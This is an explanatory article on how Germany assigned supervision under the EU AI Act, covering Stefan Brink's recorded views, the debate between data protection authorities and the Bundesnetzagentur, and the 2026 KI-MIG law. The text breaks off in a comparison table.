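# Stefan Brink on who should supervise AI in Germany under the EU AI Act

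## Who is Stefan Brink, and what did Germany have to decide?

Stefan Brink (born 1966) is a German jurist who was data protection commissioner of the state of Baden-Württemberg from 2017 to 2022 and now writes and broadcasts on data protection and artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, left each member state to decide which of its authorities would check that companies and public bodies comply. The two obvious candidates in Germany were its data protection authorities, which already examine much of the software in question, and a central federal regulator. In July 2026, Germany gave the leading role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and rail.

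That choice involved three questions: whether data protection authorities or a central body should enforce the AI Act, how the federation and the sixteen states should share the work, and how the new supervision should fit with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which continues to apply to any AI system that handles personal data. Brink worked inside data protection authorities for about fifteen years, so his opinion on all three would be valuable. The record of his views is much fuller on some of these questions than on others.

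### Career

Brink was a judge before he worked in data protection. He studied law in Mainz, Heidelberg, Dijon and Paris, took his doctorate under Hans Herbert von Arnim in Speyer and worked for the research service of the Rhineland-Palatinate parliament. He then sat as a judge at the Administrative Court in Koblenz and assisted Judge Reinhard Gaier at the Federal Constitutional Court. German administrative courts hear cases that citizens and companies bring against public authorities, so Brink had seen regulators defend their orders in court before he became a regulator.

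In 2008 Brink joined the data protection authority of Rhineland-Palatinate, where he ran the department for the private sector until 2016. From 2012 he was also the state's deputy commissioner for freedom of information. He was commissioner in Baden-Württemberg from January 2017 to December 2022, according to IAPP's *Stefan Brink*, a speaker profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. dsb.bs.ch's *Stefan Brink* (2023), a short CV for a conference in Basel, gives the same years. Since January 2023 he has headed wida in Berlin, an institute that studies the digitisation of work with attention to civil rights.

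Brink is a member of the FDP, Germany's liberal party, but the Greens nominated him in Baden-Württemberg, and the state parliament elected him with 108 of 125 votes. Party politics is therefore a poor guide to his views on regulators. In office, he fined the health insurer AOK Baden-Württemberg more than €1.2 million for failing to check and adjust its data protection measures regularly. In September 2020, he ordered an end to a list of "conspicuous" refugees and the deletion of its data.

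### Where his views are on record

Brink is not known to have said which authority he would have put in charge of the AI Act. He may well have given an opinion on his podcast, but its published notes mostly list topics and seldom record who argued what. The positions of his co-host and of his former colleagues at the data protection authorities cannot be taken as his own.

The *PinG-Podcast "Follow the Rechtsstaat"* is the largest body of material. It belongs to the journal *PinG* (*Privacy in Germany*), and its title plays on the German word for a state under the rule of law. Niko Härting, a lawyer and the journal's editor, presented the early episodes of 2022 with Max Adamek. By 2024 Brink was his regular co-host. A new episode has appeared about every nine days. Most deal with court rulings, police powers and press freedom, and AI is one subject among many. In September 2024, for example,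 he and Härting discussed the first press conference of Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the newly appointed Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (the "Federal Commissioner"), who had named AI as one of her three priorities.

The record is strongest on the relation between AI and the GDPR. It includes a 2023 letter to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Brink's account on the podcast of a hearing he attended on 5 November 2024. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had called the hearing to discuss the use of personal data to train AI models. One question, with direct consequences for AI products, was whether unlawful training "infects" a model, so that its later use is unlawful too.

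The main sources on how the federation and the states divide the work are podcast episodes about reforming data protection supervision. The topics of *Follow the rule of law episode 182* include a Hamburg initiative for a "one-for-all" approach, in which one data protection authority would act or decide for the others. PinG's *Jahresinhaltsverzeichnis* (2025), the journal's annual index, lists three columns by Brink. Their titles translate as "Errors in the system: what doesn't fit in data protection", "And yet it moves! GDPR reform gets going" and "Seldom has there been so much movement". The editors indexed the second under "data protection supervisory authority" and "digital legislation", which puts it close to the subject here. In the same year he debated with Winfried Veil, a member of the journal's editorial team, whether the GDPR was still a "gold standard", and he spoke at an IAPP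 congress on how to simplify data laws. All of this concerns data protection reform, and none of it is evidence that he favoured or opposed the Bundesnetzagentur.

Brink came closer to a theory of supervision in a November 2023 talk on how German authorities supervise public administration. In the slides, *Wie erfüllen die deutschen Aufsichtsbehörden ihre Aufgaben gegenüber der öffentlichen Verwaltung?* (Brink, 2023), he pointed out that the GDPR recognises only those who process data, and that it was Germany that distinguished between public and private bodies. Yet he saw some merit in the distinction. He said public bodies "tick differently" because they are bound by law in everything they do, answer to other legal supervisors as well, and deal with the data protection authority as colleagues, even on staff and budget. He asked whether supervision should treat them differently and answered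 "Ja bitte" (yes please). The AI Act also applies to public bodies, so the point could carry over, but Brink was talking about the GDPR, and the slides contain headings rather than a full argument.

The most recent item is a 2026 non-fiction book that Brink wrote with the artist Florian Mehnert. Its title in English is *AI and the Future of Our Society: Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, which suggests it is more about AI's place in society than about how German authorities are organised.

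### What the AI Act required of Germany

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to designate at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess certain AI systems before they go on sale, but does not normally inspect the systems itself. A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems comply with the Act and can act against those that do not. A state may give both jobs to one institution or spread them over several.

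The Act also requires these authorities to exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias. They must have enough money, technical equipment and staff, and the staff must understand AI and data as well as product safety law. The independence requirement narrowed Germany's options. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024), a private foundation, examined several existing federal bodies and concluded that neither the Federal Cartel Office nor the Federal Office for Information Security was independent enough. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute for the digital society, considers both the Bundesnetzagentur and the Federal Commissioner sufficiently independent.

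Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its AI supervisors. Two days before it ran out, Thomas Fuchs, the data protection commissioner of Hamburg, called on the federal government to act. In his authority's press release, HmbBfDI's *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025), he complained that companies and public bodies now had no official contact with binding authority on the AI Act, and that this would hurt Germany as a place to develop AI. Fuchs had a stake in the decision. He held that the Act itself makes data protection authorities responsible for high-risk AI systems in law enforcement, migration and justice, and his office was already training staff for the work. (High-risk systems are those used for purposes that the Act lists as sensitive and subjects to strict duties.) But his practical complaint was fair, because no German authority could give a company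 a binding answer on whether its product fell under the Act.

In its bill to the Bundestag, the government described implementation as mandatory and without alternative. It had considered other ways of organising the supervision but preferred none of them. The resulting law, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is dated 22 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Law Gazette six days later, almost a year late. Its core is the KI-MIG, an act "on market surveillance and the promotion of innovation", which names the authorities and sets their tasks. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) described its new role as central coordination, with direct supervision in product sectors that no authority had regulated before.

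### Supervising products and supervising data

The term "market surveillance" comes from product safety law, which covers products such as toys, machines and medical devices. Much of the AI Act works in the same way. For example, a program that ranks job applicants is a high-risk AI system because hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Before selling the program, the maker must assess its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and design it so that a person can oversee it. A market surveillance authority can then demand the documentation, test the program and order the maker to correct it or take it off the market, which affects every customer at once. Employers who use the program also have duties, such as following the instructions and assigning someone competent to oversee it, but most of the burden falls on the maker.

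A data protection authority starts with the applicant instead. It checks whether a particular employer has a legal basis for processing a particular person's data, whether the employer told applicants about the processing, and how long it stores the data. An employer can break the GDPR with a faultless program by feeding the program data it has no right to use, while another employer may use the same program lawfully.

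The tools also differ. In his 2023 slides, Brink arranged the tools of data protection supervision as a ladder. At the bottom are public information and advice for the people affected and those who process their data. Next come help with self-regulation, warnings and reprimands, binding orders, which an authority can also issue against another public authority, and finally fines. Much of this work is slow and deals with individual cases, and complaints drive a good part of it. Under the GDPR, a person can complain to the authority and go to court if it does nothing. The AI Act also allows complaints, but market surveillance authorities need only take them into account when planning their checks.

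Work under the AI Act would therefore have required data protection authorities to learn a different kind of supervision. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act to impact GDPR application, Hamburg Data Protection Commission says* that Markus Wünschelbaum of the Hamburg authority acknowledged this in May 2025. He expected the product safety approach to require "a shift in mentality" among data protection authorities, and technical standards to shape what counts as compliance. His view deserves some weight because his own authority was preparing for the job.

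The two laws still overlap in practice. The program that ranks applicants falls under both, and one defect can violate both. If the training data is skewed against older applicants, the product is faulty and the processing may be unfair. In *Herausforderungen für DSB durch KI-VO und Datenregulierung*, Schmidl, of the Austrian data protection authority, quotes the relevant recital of the AI Act, which says that the Act leaves the tasks, powers and independence of data protection authorities untouched. The German Federal Commissioner's office, the BfDI (2026), made the same point to the Bundestag in March 2026. So whichever authority Germany chose for the AI Act, the data protection authorities would go on examining AI systems that process personal data. The choice could add a second supervisor for these systems or give the existing one a second job.

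Some cases do fall under only one law. An AI system that helps control a gas network may be high-risk under the AI Act without processing any personal data, and a shop's customer list falls under the GDPR even if no AI system uses it.

### Who supervises data protection in Germany

Most EU countries have one data protection authority. *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht* (Martini and Botta, 2022) counts eighteen in Germany: one for the federation, one for each of fifteen states, and two for Bavaria, which supervises companies and public bodies separately. Brink's slides say "at least" eighteen, which is sensible because churches and public broadcasters have their own supervisors.

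The Federal Commissioner is the best known of them but has a narrower remit than the title suggests. The office supervises federal ministries and agencies, as well as telecoms and postal companies. Moritz Hennemann has held it since autumn 2026. He set out his priorities on 6 October, a few days after taking over, as Dachwitz (2026) reported in *„Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen“*. Most private companies answer to the authority of the state where they have their main office, as do that state's own public bodies, from ministries to schools and town halls. A software firm in Stuttgart therefore deals with the office that Brink used to run, and a competitor in Hamburg deals with Fuchs.

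Each of these authorities is independent, so no minister may tell it how to decide a case. They coordinate through the Data Protection Conference, the joint body of the federal and state authorities, but two of them can still interpret the same provision of the GDPR differently. That is a nuisance for a company that sells the same software all over the country. The state authorities see the advantages of being close at hand. In *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes*, a paper they adopted unanimously on 18 June 2026, they wrote that small and medium-sized companies and citizens in particular make heavy use of local supervision. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the paper also calls for stronger coordination and faster procedures, so they were not defending the system exactly as it stood.

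## Should data protection authorities or the Bundesnetzagentur supervise AI?

Brink has taken no known public position on this choice, and the published notes to the two most relevant podcast episodes, both from autumn 2024, record none. The notes to the 10 September episode of the *PinG-Podcast "Follow the Rechtsstaat"* mention the new Federal Commissioner's "red lines" but no opinion on who should enforce the AI Act, although her office stood to gain considerable power if data protection authorities got the job. The hearing that Brink described on 21 November was about GDPR questions, such as whether an AI model contains personal data and whether a company's "legitimate interests" can justify processing it. Someone who cares about those questions could still prefer either supervisor.

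The public argument over whether data protection authorities or the Bundesnetzagentur should supervise AI in Germany ran from May 2024 to July 2026.

### The claim of May 2024

The Data Protection Conference (DSK) published its position paper, *Nationale Zuständigkeiten für die Verordnung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (2024), on 3 May 2024, three months before the AI Act entered into force. In it, the data protection authorities said they were ready to take on market surveillance for AI in general and explained how they would divide it. The Federal Commissioner would supervise AI systems that companies offer as products throughout Germany. If a company or public body developed or used AI only for its own purposes, the authority that already supervised its data protection would be responsible. The Federal Commissioner would also represent Germany on the European AI Board, where the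 member states coordinate their work on the Act. Regulators of particular sectors, such as finance and motor vehicles, would keep their responsibilities.

The Conference mainly argued that if the data protection authorities supervised AI, companies, public bodies and citizens would usually deal with only one authority, since the data protection authorities would go on examining most AI systems anyway. It also pointed to its members' independence, their long experience with advice and complaints, and their established ways of reaching common positions. It added that the new work would need extra money and staff.

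The European Data Protection Board backed the claim on 16 July 2024 in its *Erklärung 3/2024 zur Rolle der Datenschutzbehörden*. It stressed data protection authorities' existing experience and expertise, as heise online's *AI Act* reported. The Board is itself made up of representatives of data protection authorities, so it was commenting on its own members' role. Experts at a German hearing that spring leaned more towards the Bundesnetzagentur, according to heise online's *AI regulation*.

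### One contact for whom?

Companies mostly wanted a central body. Verena Pausder, chair of the German Startup Association, called for strong central market supervision instead of "a federal confusion of competencies", according to heise online. She thought it small-minded that 17 data protection authorities were discussing an unnecessarily complicated solution. In its comment *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband praised the plan for a centre at the Bundesnetzagentur because start-ups and smaller firms would at last have a clear contact. Kilian (2026), who assessed the bill for the Bundestag from the perspective of business practice, welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur because effective enforcement needs the same level of supervision everywhere.

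The data protection authorities also promised a single contact. Their Conference offered each company one authority for the AI Act and the GDPR together, while the Bundesnetzagentur could offer one authority for the AI Act across the whole country. In their 2024 study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Mario Martini and Jonas Botta found the Federal Commissioner "particularly promising" at first sight as AI supervisor. But most private companies would still have had two supervisors, they found, because the state authorities would have kept their data protection work.

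The Conference's plan would have solved only part of this problem. An employer in Hamburg that used a program to rank job applicants would have dealt with the Hamburg authority on both laws. But the firm in Stuttgart that sold the program nationwide would have answered to the Federal Commissioner under the AI Act and to Brink's old office under the GDPR. The plan would have spared users of AI a second supervisor more often than it spared makers. Since makers carry most of the duties under the AI Act, the companies had the stronger argument on this point.

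### Experience and conflicts of interest

In its draft, the federal government gave two reasons for passing over the Federal Commissioner. It wanted to avoid splitting the work between several authorities, as the Weizenbaum-Institut noted, and it said data protection authorities had too little experience with product regulation. The Data Protection Conference had itself described the AI Act as essentially product regulation in May 2024, and Wünschelbaum made much the same admission in referring to a "shift in mentality". According to IEP Berlin (2026), a European policy institute, the government preferred the Bundesnetzagentur because it already regulates complex technical infrastructure, so it could start quickly and Germany would not need to build a new authority.

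Comments from Hamburg on the draft argued that data protection authorities' lack of experience with products did not outweigh their recognised expertise in protecting individual rights. They added that most other EU countries involved their data protection authorities more closely, and that Germany was risking infringement proceedings. The strength of this argument depends on the AI system. A product inspector should check whether the maker of a hiring program has kept proper technical documentation, but whether a police force may scan the faces of everyone in a railway station is mainly a question of fundamental rights, with which data protection authorities have far more practice.

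Martini and Botta also warned that doing both jobs could create a conflict of interest for data protection authorities. The AI Act asks national authorities to support innovation, partly by running regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under an authority's guidance. An authority that had guided a start-up for a year might be reluctant to find afterwards that the product broke the GDPR. The Data Protection Conference wanted both roles, and in October 2025 it asked for explicit permission for its members to run AI sandboxes with a focus on data protection. It pointed out that companies which follow the guidance there in good faith are exempt from fines.

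The objection is weaker than it looks because it applies to both authorities. Data protection authorities have always advised people whom they may later have to fine, and Brink's 2023 slides include both advice and fines in a graduated list of tools. The Bundesnetzagentur now has the same mix of tasks under the AI Act, since it runs a sandbox, advises small firms and enforces the law. The conflict between advising and enforcing is a good reason to separate departments within an authority, but it helps little in choosing between authorities.

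By autumn 2025 the data protection authorities had reduced their demands. In a September press release from the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2025), the state authorities said that the Bundesnetzagentur did not need all the powers and that they did not need all of market surveillance themselves. They still wanted the part that, in their reading, the AI Act had reserved for them.

### Police facial recognition and Article 74(8)

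Article 74(8) of the AI Act sets a special rule for high-risk AI systems in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and elections. It also covers biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces or other bodily features, when they are used for these purposes. For all these systems, a member state may choose a data protection authority as the market surveillance authority, or another authority "designated pursuant to the same conditions" (quoted by the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). Those conditions come from Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice, which requires complete independence.

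The Federal Police might want to compare the faces on station cameras with a list of wanted people. The AI Act generally forbids the police to do this in real time in public places, but allows exceptions. If an exception applies, somebody has to check that the program is accurate enough and that its maker has met the duties for high-risk systems. The government proposed giving this job to a new "independent AI market surveillance chamber" inside the Bundesnetzagentur rather than to the Federal Commissioner, who already supervises the Federal Police on data protection.

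DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (10 October 2025) criticised the plan. The Conference read the words about another authority as meant for countries where a separate independent body already enforces the police directive. Germany has no such body apart from its data protection authorities. The Conference cited recital 159 of the AI Act, which refers to powers that the directive has already given the market surveillance authorities, so a chamber that did not yet exist could not qualify. The Conference also said that EU lawmakers had agreed to the exceptions for police facial recognition only because suitable supervision was assured. It objected that the data protection authorities would continue to check the same police systems, so the chamber would create the double structure that the government said it wanted to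 avoid.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor who works on AI regulation, came to a similar view. He told the Science Media Center that it made sense to rely on existing sector regulators and to pool expertise at the Bundesnetzagentur. But he read the AI Act as requiring data protection authorities to supervise AI used in biometrics, law enforcement, justice and elections, so he thought the chamber might breach EU law. Sombetzki (2026), another of the experts who wrote to the Bundestag, also welcomed the central contact point and had reservations about the chamber.

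The claim that only a data protection authority qualifies is hard to reconcile with the text, which expressly allows an alternative. The Conference itself accused the government of passing up a "possibility" under Article 74(8), which suggests an option rather than a duty. A narrower argument is that the alternative must be an authority that already exists. Simmons & Simmons considers this arguable on the wording it quotes but notes that other language versions are more open.

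The doubts about the chamber's independence are more serious. Under the law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt in July 2026, the chamber acts with complete independence and may neither seek nor accept instructions. But its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur, and they also run that agency, which the Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs partly supervises. The chamber has its own office but otherwise uses the agency's staff and funds. Staff answer only to the chamber while working for it, then presumably return to their usual superiors. The law sets no qualifications for the members beyond the posts they already hold. While the bill was in parliament, critics raised both the qualifications and the budget, and some in the Bundestag wanted a more separate unit, modelled on Germany's law for the Digital Services Act.

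The law also limits what the chamber can do about the cameras in the station. It can examine the program, but it may not review whether a particular search met the legal conditions for ordering one. It cannot fine the Federal Police for a violation, because the KI-MIG rules out fines against public bodies. Before acting against any public body, it must let that body's own supervisor comment, which for the Federal Police is the interior ministry. It can skip this step in an emergency, except when the body is a law enforcement agency.

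No court has yet ruled on the chamber. A ruling is most likely to come after the chamber's first important order, such as one forcing a maker to withdraw a facial recognition program. The maker could argue that Germany never validly designated the chamber, and if a court agreed, the order would lose its legal basis. Choosing the data protection authorities would have avoided this risk, so their case for supervising AI was strongest in policing.

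### What the KI-MIG decided

The bill reached the Bundestag in March 2026, and the Bundestag still had not passed it at the end of May. It adopted the bill on 11 June, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, consented on 10 July. Pappelbaum (2026) reported in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* that an earlier call for the mediation committee, which negotiates between the two, had failed. The law entered into force on 29 July, the day after publication.

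The Bundesgesetzblatt text makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for every AI system that the law does not give to someone else. The exceptions are numerous:

| Example | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| A program that ranks job applicants for a private company | Bundesnetzagentur |
| A bank's credit scoring system | Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (BaFin) |
| AI in a medical device or a toy | The authority that already checks this kind of product |
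| Facial recognition by the Federal Police | The independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI that a state's schools or police use | An authority that the state chooses |
| AI that a media company uses for journalism or advertising | An authority under state law |

The fifth row reflects a constitutional objection the Data Protection Conference had raised to federal supervision of state bodies. It also narrows the chamber's role considerably, because most German police officers work for the states.

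A special rule applies to the tax administration. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act, it may act only with the agreement of the Federal Ministry of Finance. It can set the ministry a deadline, but if they have not agreed by then, the case goes to the ministry, which then supervises its own tax administration. This is difficult to reconcile with the independence that the AI Act requires of every market surveillance authority.

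The Bundesnetzagentur was also given the coordinating tasks. It is Germany's single point of contact for the European Commission and the other member states, and it takes complaints and forwards them to the right authority. A new coordination centre at the agency helps the other authorities with difficult cases and works towards a uniform interpretation of the law. During the parliamentary debate, the Bundestag's digital committee added a requirement that the agency keep a non-public register of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure.

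The federal law gave the data protection authorities no general market surveillance role, but other authorities must involve them in cases that touch on data protection. Companies got the single point of contact they had asked for, although supervision is still divided among several authorities. Botta remained unconvinced by parts of the arrangement. In an interview announced in iRights.Lab's *prompt/ august 2026* (2026), he discussed the difficulties of having so many competent authorities.

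### Staff

The government planned a small staff for the Bundesnetzagentur's new role. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill of March 2026, provided for 33.2 full-time posts for specialist work, 23 of them in the highest grade of the civil service, and 9.8 for shared services, for a total of 43. The government estimated that these posts would cost about €6.2 million a year. It estimated a further €6.3 million a year for running costs such as IT systems, the sandbox and a connection to the EU's database, plus a one-off €3 million. The agency may have hired a different number of people than planned.

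Forty-three posts are not many for a country of Germany's size, since the Bundesnetzagentur has to inspect products, answer small firms, handle complaints, run a sandbox and supply the chamber with staff. The bill also set aside 13 posts at the Federal Office for Information Security and about €1 million a year for the Federal Commissioner. The government evidently expected the AI Act to create work for data protection supervisors, even though it had given the Bundesnetzagentur the leading role.

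The staffing figures in the bill were provisional and could be adjusted after a review. The KI-MIG requires a first review of the whole structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. A second must follow within three years of the law's entry into force, and the government must ask the authorities as part of that review whether they have enough money, equipment and staff.

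## Should the federation or the states be in charge?

Brink's clearest statement on this question concerns data protection, not AI. In December 2021, his office welcomed the new federal government's coalition agreement in a press release, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Datenschutz und Digitalisierung im neuen Koalitionsvertrag der Ampel* (2021). According to the release, the state commissioners would remain fully responsible for companies and public bodies in their states, where they could advise people directly. Demands to centralise the supervision of companies in a federal authority were therefore "vom Tisch" (off the table).

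Brink himself is quoted on a related plan to give the Data Protection Conference a firmer institutional basis. He called it good news because it would make the exchange between the authorities simpler and more reliable. The remark about centralisation does not quote him, but it came from the office he led, so it is fair to treat it as his official position at the time. However, few commissioners would welcome losing half their work, and Brink left office a year later, so he may think differently now.

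He had spoken more freely that May on his authority's podcast, in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Drei Jahre DSGVO* (2021). He complained, among other things, that the GDPR was enforced unevenly. He said his own authority was very well equipped, but others had done well if they managed to administer themselves. The authorities he criticised by country were all foreign, including the Irish and the Hungarian. He wanted Europe's authorities to develop a common understanding of their work within five years, and thought the whole GDPR project would be in question if they failed. So he cared about uniformity and expected it to come from cooperation.

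Brink also complained that the GDPR places no duties on the makers of software. An authority therefore has to approach the business that uses a program, and that business replies that it bought the program off the shelf and has no influence over a huge supplier. Brink called this a design flaw that urgently needed fixing. The AI Act fixes it for AI systems by putting most duties on the maker. Although Brink did not draw this conclusion, his complaint also gives some support to central supervision, because a maker sells in all sixteen states and one authority can deal with it once.

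### Four podcast episodes in 2026

In May 2026 the Greens and the CDU, the parties of Baden-Württemberg's new government, agreed to cut 40 per cent of the posts at Brink's former office. They justified the cut by pointing to two earlier decisions, to pool powers in data protection supervision and to concentrate AI market surveillance at federal level. The Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, a civil rights association, quoted this part of their agreement in its press release *Baden-Württemberg* (2026).

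Frank Spaeing, who chairs the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, accepted that how supervision is organised was open to debate but said that weakening it was unlawful. He cited a ruling of the European Court of Justice against Hungary, which had ended its data protection commissioner's term early while reorganising the authority. That ruling protects a commissioner's term of office but not the number of posts in the office. His other argument is better. The GDPR entitles authorities to the resources they need, and his association expects complaints to keep rising because of AI. If Stuttgart cut the posts before the federation took over the work, the office would have to handle the same complaints with three-fifths of its staff.

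Brink and Härting discussed the cuts in episode 174 of their podcast. The notes published by Härting's law firm end the topic with the question "Robbing Peter to pay Paul?", which sounds sceptical but is not attributed to either man. It may reflect only Härting's opinion, since the two sometimes disagree. According to the same notes, Brink found the judgment in a betting company's failed lawsuit against the magazine *Der Spiegel* unsettling, while Härting found it well-founded.

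Brink and Härting discussed the Hamburg initiative in episode 182. In episode 183 they discussed the "Stuttgart Initiatives", the state authorities' reform paper of June 2026, and a one-for-all approach to decisions. Episode 185 covered the planned reform of data protection supervision as a whole. Brink evidently followed the reform closely, but the notes list only the topics.

### Why a federal agency cannot simply supervise a state school

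Under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, the states carry out federal laws unless it provides otherwise. Lawyers apply the same principle to EU law. However, the federation may create a central agency for a subject on which it can legislate, including business regulation. The Bundesnetzagentur can therefore inspect a hiring program that a Stuttgart firm sells to private employers.

State bodies such as schools are different. Suppose a state school in Hamburg uses an AI system to grade essays, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. If the Bundesnetzagentur could order the school to stop, a federal agency would be giving orders to a state's administration in a field where the federation has very little say. The Basic Law lets the federal government oversee how the states carry out federal law, but this oversight normally goes through the state governments. The Data Protection Conference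 and states such as Hamburg objected on these grounds to federal supervision of state bodies, including schools, police forces and ordinary government offices.

One can reply that market surveillance targets products. An agency that makes a software company correct its grading program is not giving the school an order, even if the school has to do without the program for a while. This argument works quite well for software that a state buys. It works badly when a state develops its own system, or when the problem is how officials use a system, because then the agency has to give the order to the state.

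The KI-MIG avoids the conflict by letting each state choose the authority that supervises AI used by its public bodies. In a February summary of the government's bill, KI Bundesverband (2026) noted that sixteen state authorities would remain responsible for education, social affairs and similar fields. A company that sells grading software to schools across Germany could therefore have to deal with many supervisors, despite the central contact point that start-ups had welcomed.

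Each state must now choose who supervises AI in its own public bodies, a smaller version of the choice the federation made in July. A state could give the job to its data protection authority, which already knows its schools and offices, or to an authority with experience of inspecting products. For police systems, the data protection authority is the legally safer choice because the special conditions of Article 74(8) apply to the states too. Baden-Württemberg's coalition wanted AI market surveillance concentrated at federal level, but the KI-MIG still requires the state to provide supervision for its own public bodies. Some of the work will therefore stay in the state, though not necessarily at Brink's old office.

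### The plan to centralise data protection

While the AI law was going through parliament, there was a second dispute over who should supervise companies under the GDPR. The federal coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD had promised in 2025 to pool this supervision "in the interest of business". Dachwitz (2025) reported in *Kommt der Kahlschlag?* that by September 2025 the SPD and the state authorities had made concrete proposals, while the CDU and CSU had not disclosed theirs.

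*Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that the cabinet adopted key points from Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt on 2 December 2026. Under them, the Federal Commissioner would supervise business "as completely as possible", while the states would keep supervising their own public bodies and all "non-commercial" organisations. The Federal Commissioner would also become responsible for "data use", get an advisory board with members from business, labour, research and civil society, and could open local branches if needed. A president elected by the Bundestag and a vice-president elected by the Bundesrat would lead the enlarged authority. These are only key points, and the government has announced the reform of the Federal Data Protection Act itself for 2027.

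Companies have complained about the present system for years. In October 2025 Bitkom (2025), the association of Germany's digital industry, blamed it for differing interpretations, slow coordination and inconsistent decisions that make it hard for companies to plan. The government agrees, and Bundesregierung's *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht im Kabinett* (2026) presents the reform as a way to make data protection law more uniform and so relieve companies. The headline of heise online's *Data protection officer prepared for data use mandate and economic oversight* indicates that Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, then Federal Commissioner, had declared herself ready for the task.

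Some companies would benefit more than others. A company with its main office in Stuttgart already has one principal supervisor in Germany, even if it has customers in every state, so it would gain mainly from knowing that a competitor in Hamburg faced the same interpretation of the law. A corporate group with subsidiaries in several states would gain more, because it could replace several supervisors with one. A bakery with a question about its cameras would mainly find that the person answering it was probably further away.

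The state authorities have made that distance their main argument. In March 2025, Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, stressed on their behalf that they knew local conditions and were easy to reach (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, *Koalitionspläne zum Datenschutz bringen Nachteile für die regionale Wirtschaft*, 2025). Hesse's data protection authority, HBDI (2026), added that a regional office makes people less hesitant to exercise their rights, and that only local authorities can advise and mediate effectively. The claim that only local authorities can do this goes too far, since much advice is now given by telephone or video. But someone who complains about an employer needs a contact who stays with the case, and a central authority would have to make a point of arranging that.

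In a survey by the foundation Stiftung Datenschutz, 48.1 per cent of top managers in private companies rated a high level of data protection as important or very important for the EU as a business location. HBDI (2026) cited the survey in a companion paper proposing ways to pool expertise without centralising. The result is weak support for regional supervision, because a manager who values data protection may still prefer a single federal authority.

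The state data protection authorities also dispute that centralisation would save money. In the Stuttgart Initiatives, they list as "myths" the ideas that centralisation makes supervision more efficient and that complaints are a mass business that an authority can simply scale up. They have a point about complaints, because if a tenant objects to a neighbour's camera, somebody has to establish where it is aimed, whichever authority handles the case.

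Nobody has a reliable figure for the staff required. The state authorities estimated that the Federal Commissioner's office would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900. Specht-Riemenschneider put the number of extra staff between the high tens and the low hundreds. The states had reason to make the plan look expensive, and the Federal Commissioner had reason to make it look manageable. Dachwitz reported that the key points give no number and make the plan subject to funding. He warned that too few staff would inevitably mean weaker supervision, because complaints already leave the authorities little time to start inspections of their own.

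The state authorities also call the plan legally untenable, which is a strong claim given the federation's power to create agencies for business regulation. But such an agency must be able to do its work centrally, and a regional tier of federal authorities would need the Bundesrat's consent. The government apparently does not intend to ask for that consent, which may be why the key points describe the possible branches as dependent offices. The line between commercial and non-commercial bodies could also cause disputes. German trade law does not normally treat doctors and lawyers in private practice as running a trade, so the states might keep supervising them while a private hospital chain moved to the Federal Commissioner.

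### One authority for all

Hamburg proposed a less drastic reform in July 2026. Companies and researchers working in several states would deal with only one data protection authority, avoiding duplicate checks, as Tageblatt's *Hamburg drängt auf einheitliche Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026) reported. If hospitals in Hamburg, Hanover and Stuttgart wanted to pool patient data for a study, for example, one authority would examine the project for all three. The state authorities would remain, and the Federal Commissioner would not need hundreds of new staff.

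The constitution also limits this approach, because each state is responsible for its own administration. Martini and Botta wrote in 2022 that joint supervision must cover a narrowly defined field, have an objective reason and leave no doubt about who is responsible. A rule that applies only to cases that cross state borders and puts one named authority in charge has a good chance of meeting these conditions. But it would do less for uniformity, because two competitors with different lead authorities could still get different answers to the same question, unless those answers also bound the other authorities.

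By September, the Bundesrat had its own bill to reform data protection supervision, according to Stiftung Datenschutz's *DatenschutzWoche vom 7. September 2026* (2026). When the cabinet presented its key points in December, the state data protection authorities responded in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (2026) that the Stuttgart Initiatives and the Bundesrat's decision offered the effective way to reform. Brink's earlier position looks closer to cooperation between the states than to centralisation, but this is only an inference from a press release his office issued in 2021.

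### What centralisation would change for AI

The centralisation plan would weaken one of the main arguments against making the Federal Commissioner Germany's AI supervisor. In their study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Martini and Botta objected that most companies would still have two supervisors. They based this objection on the law as it stood in 2024, which the cabinet now wants to change.

| Who is supervised | AI Act authority | GDPR authority today | GDPR authority under the key points |
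|---|---|---|---|
| A Stuttgart firm that sells a hiring program | Bundesnetzagentur | Baden-Württemberg's commissioner | Federal Commissioner |
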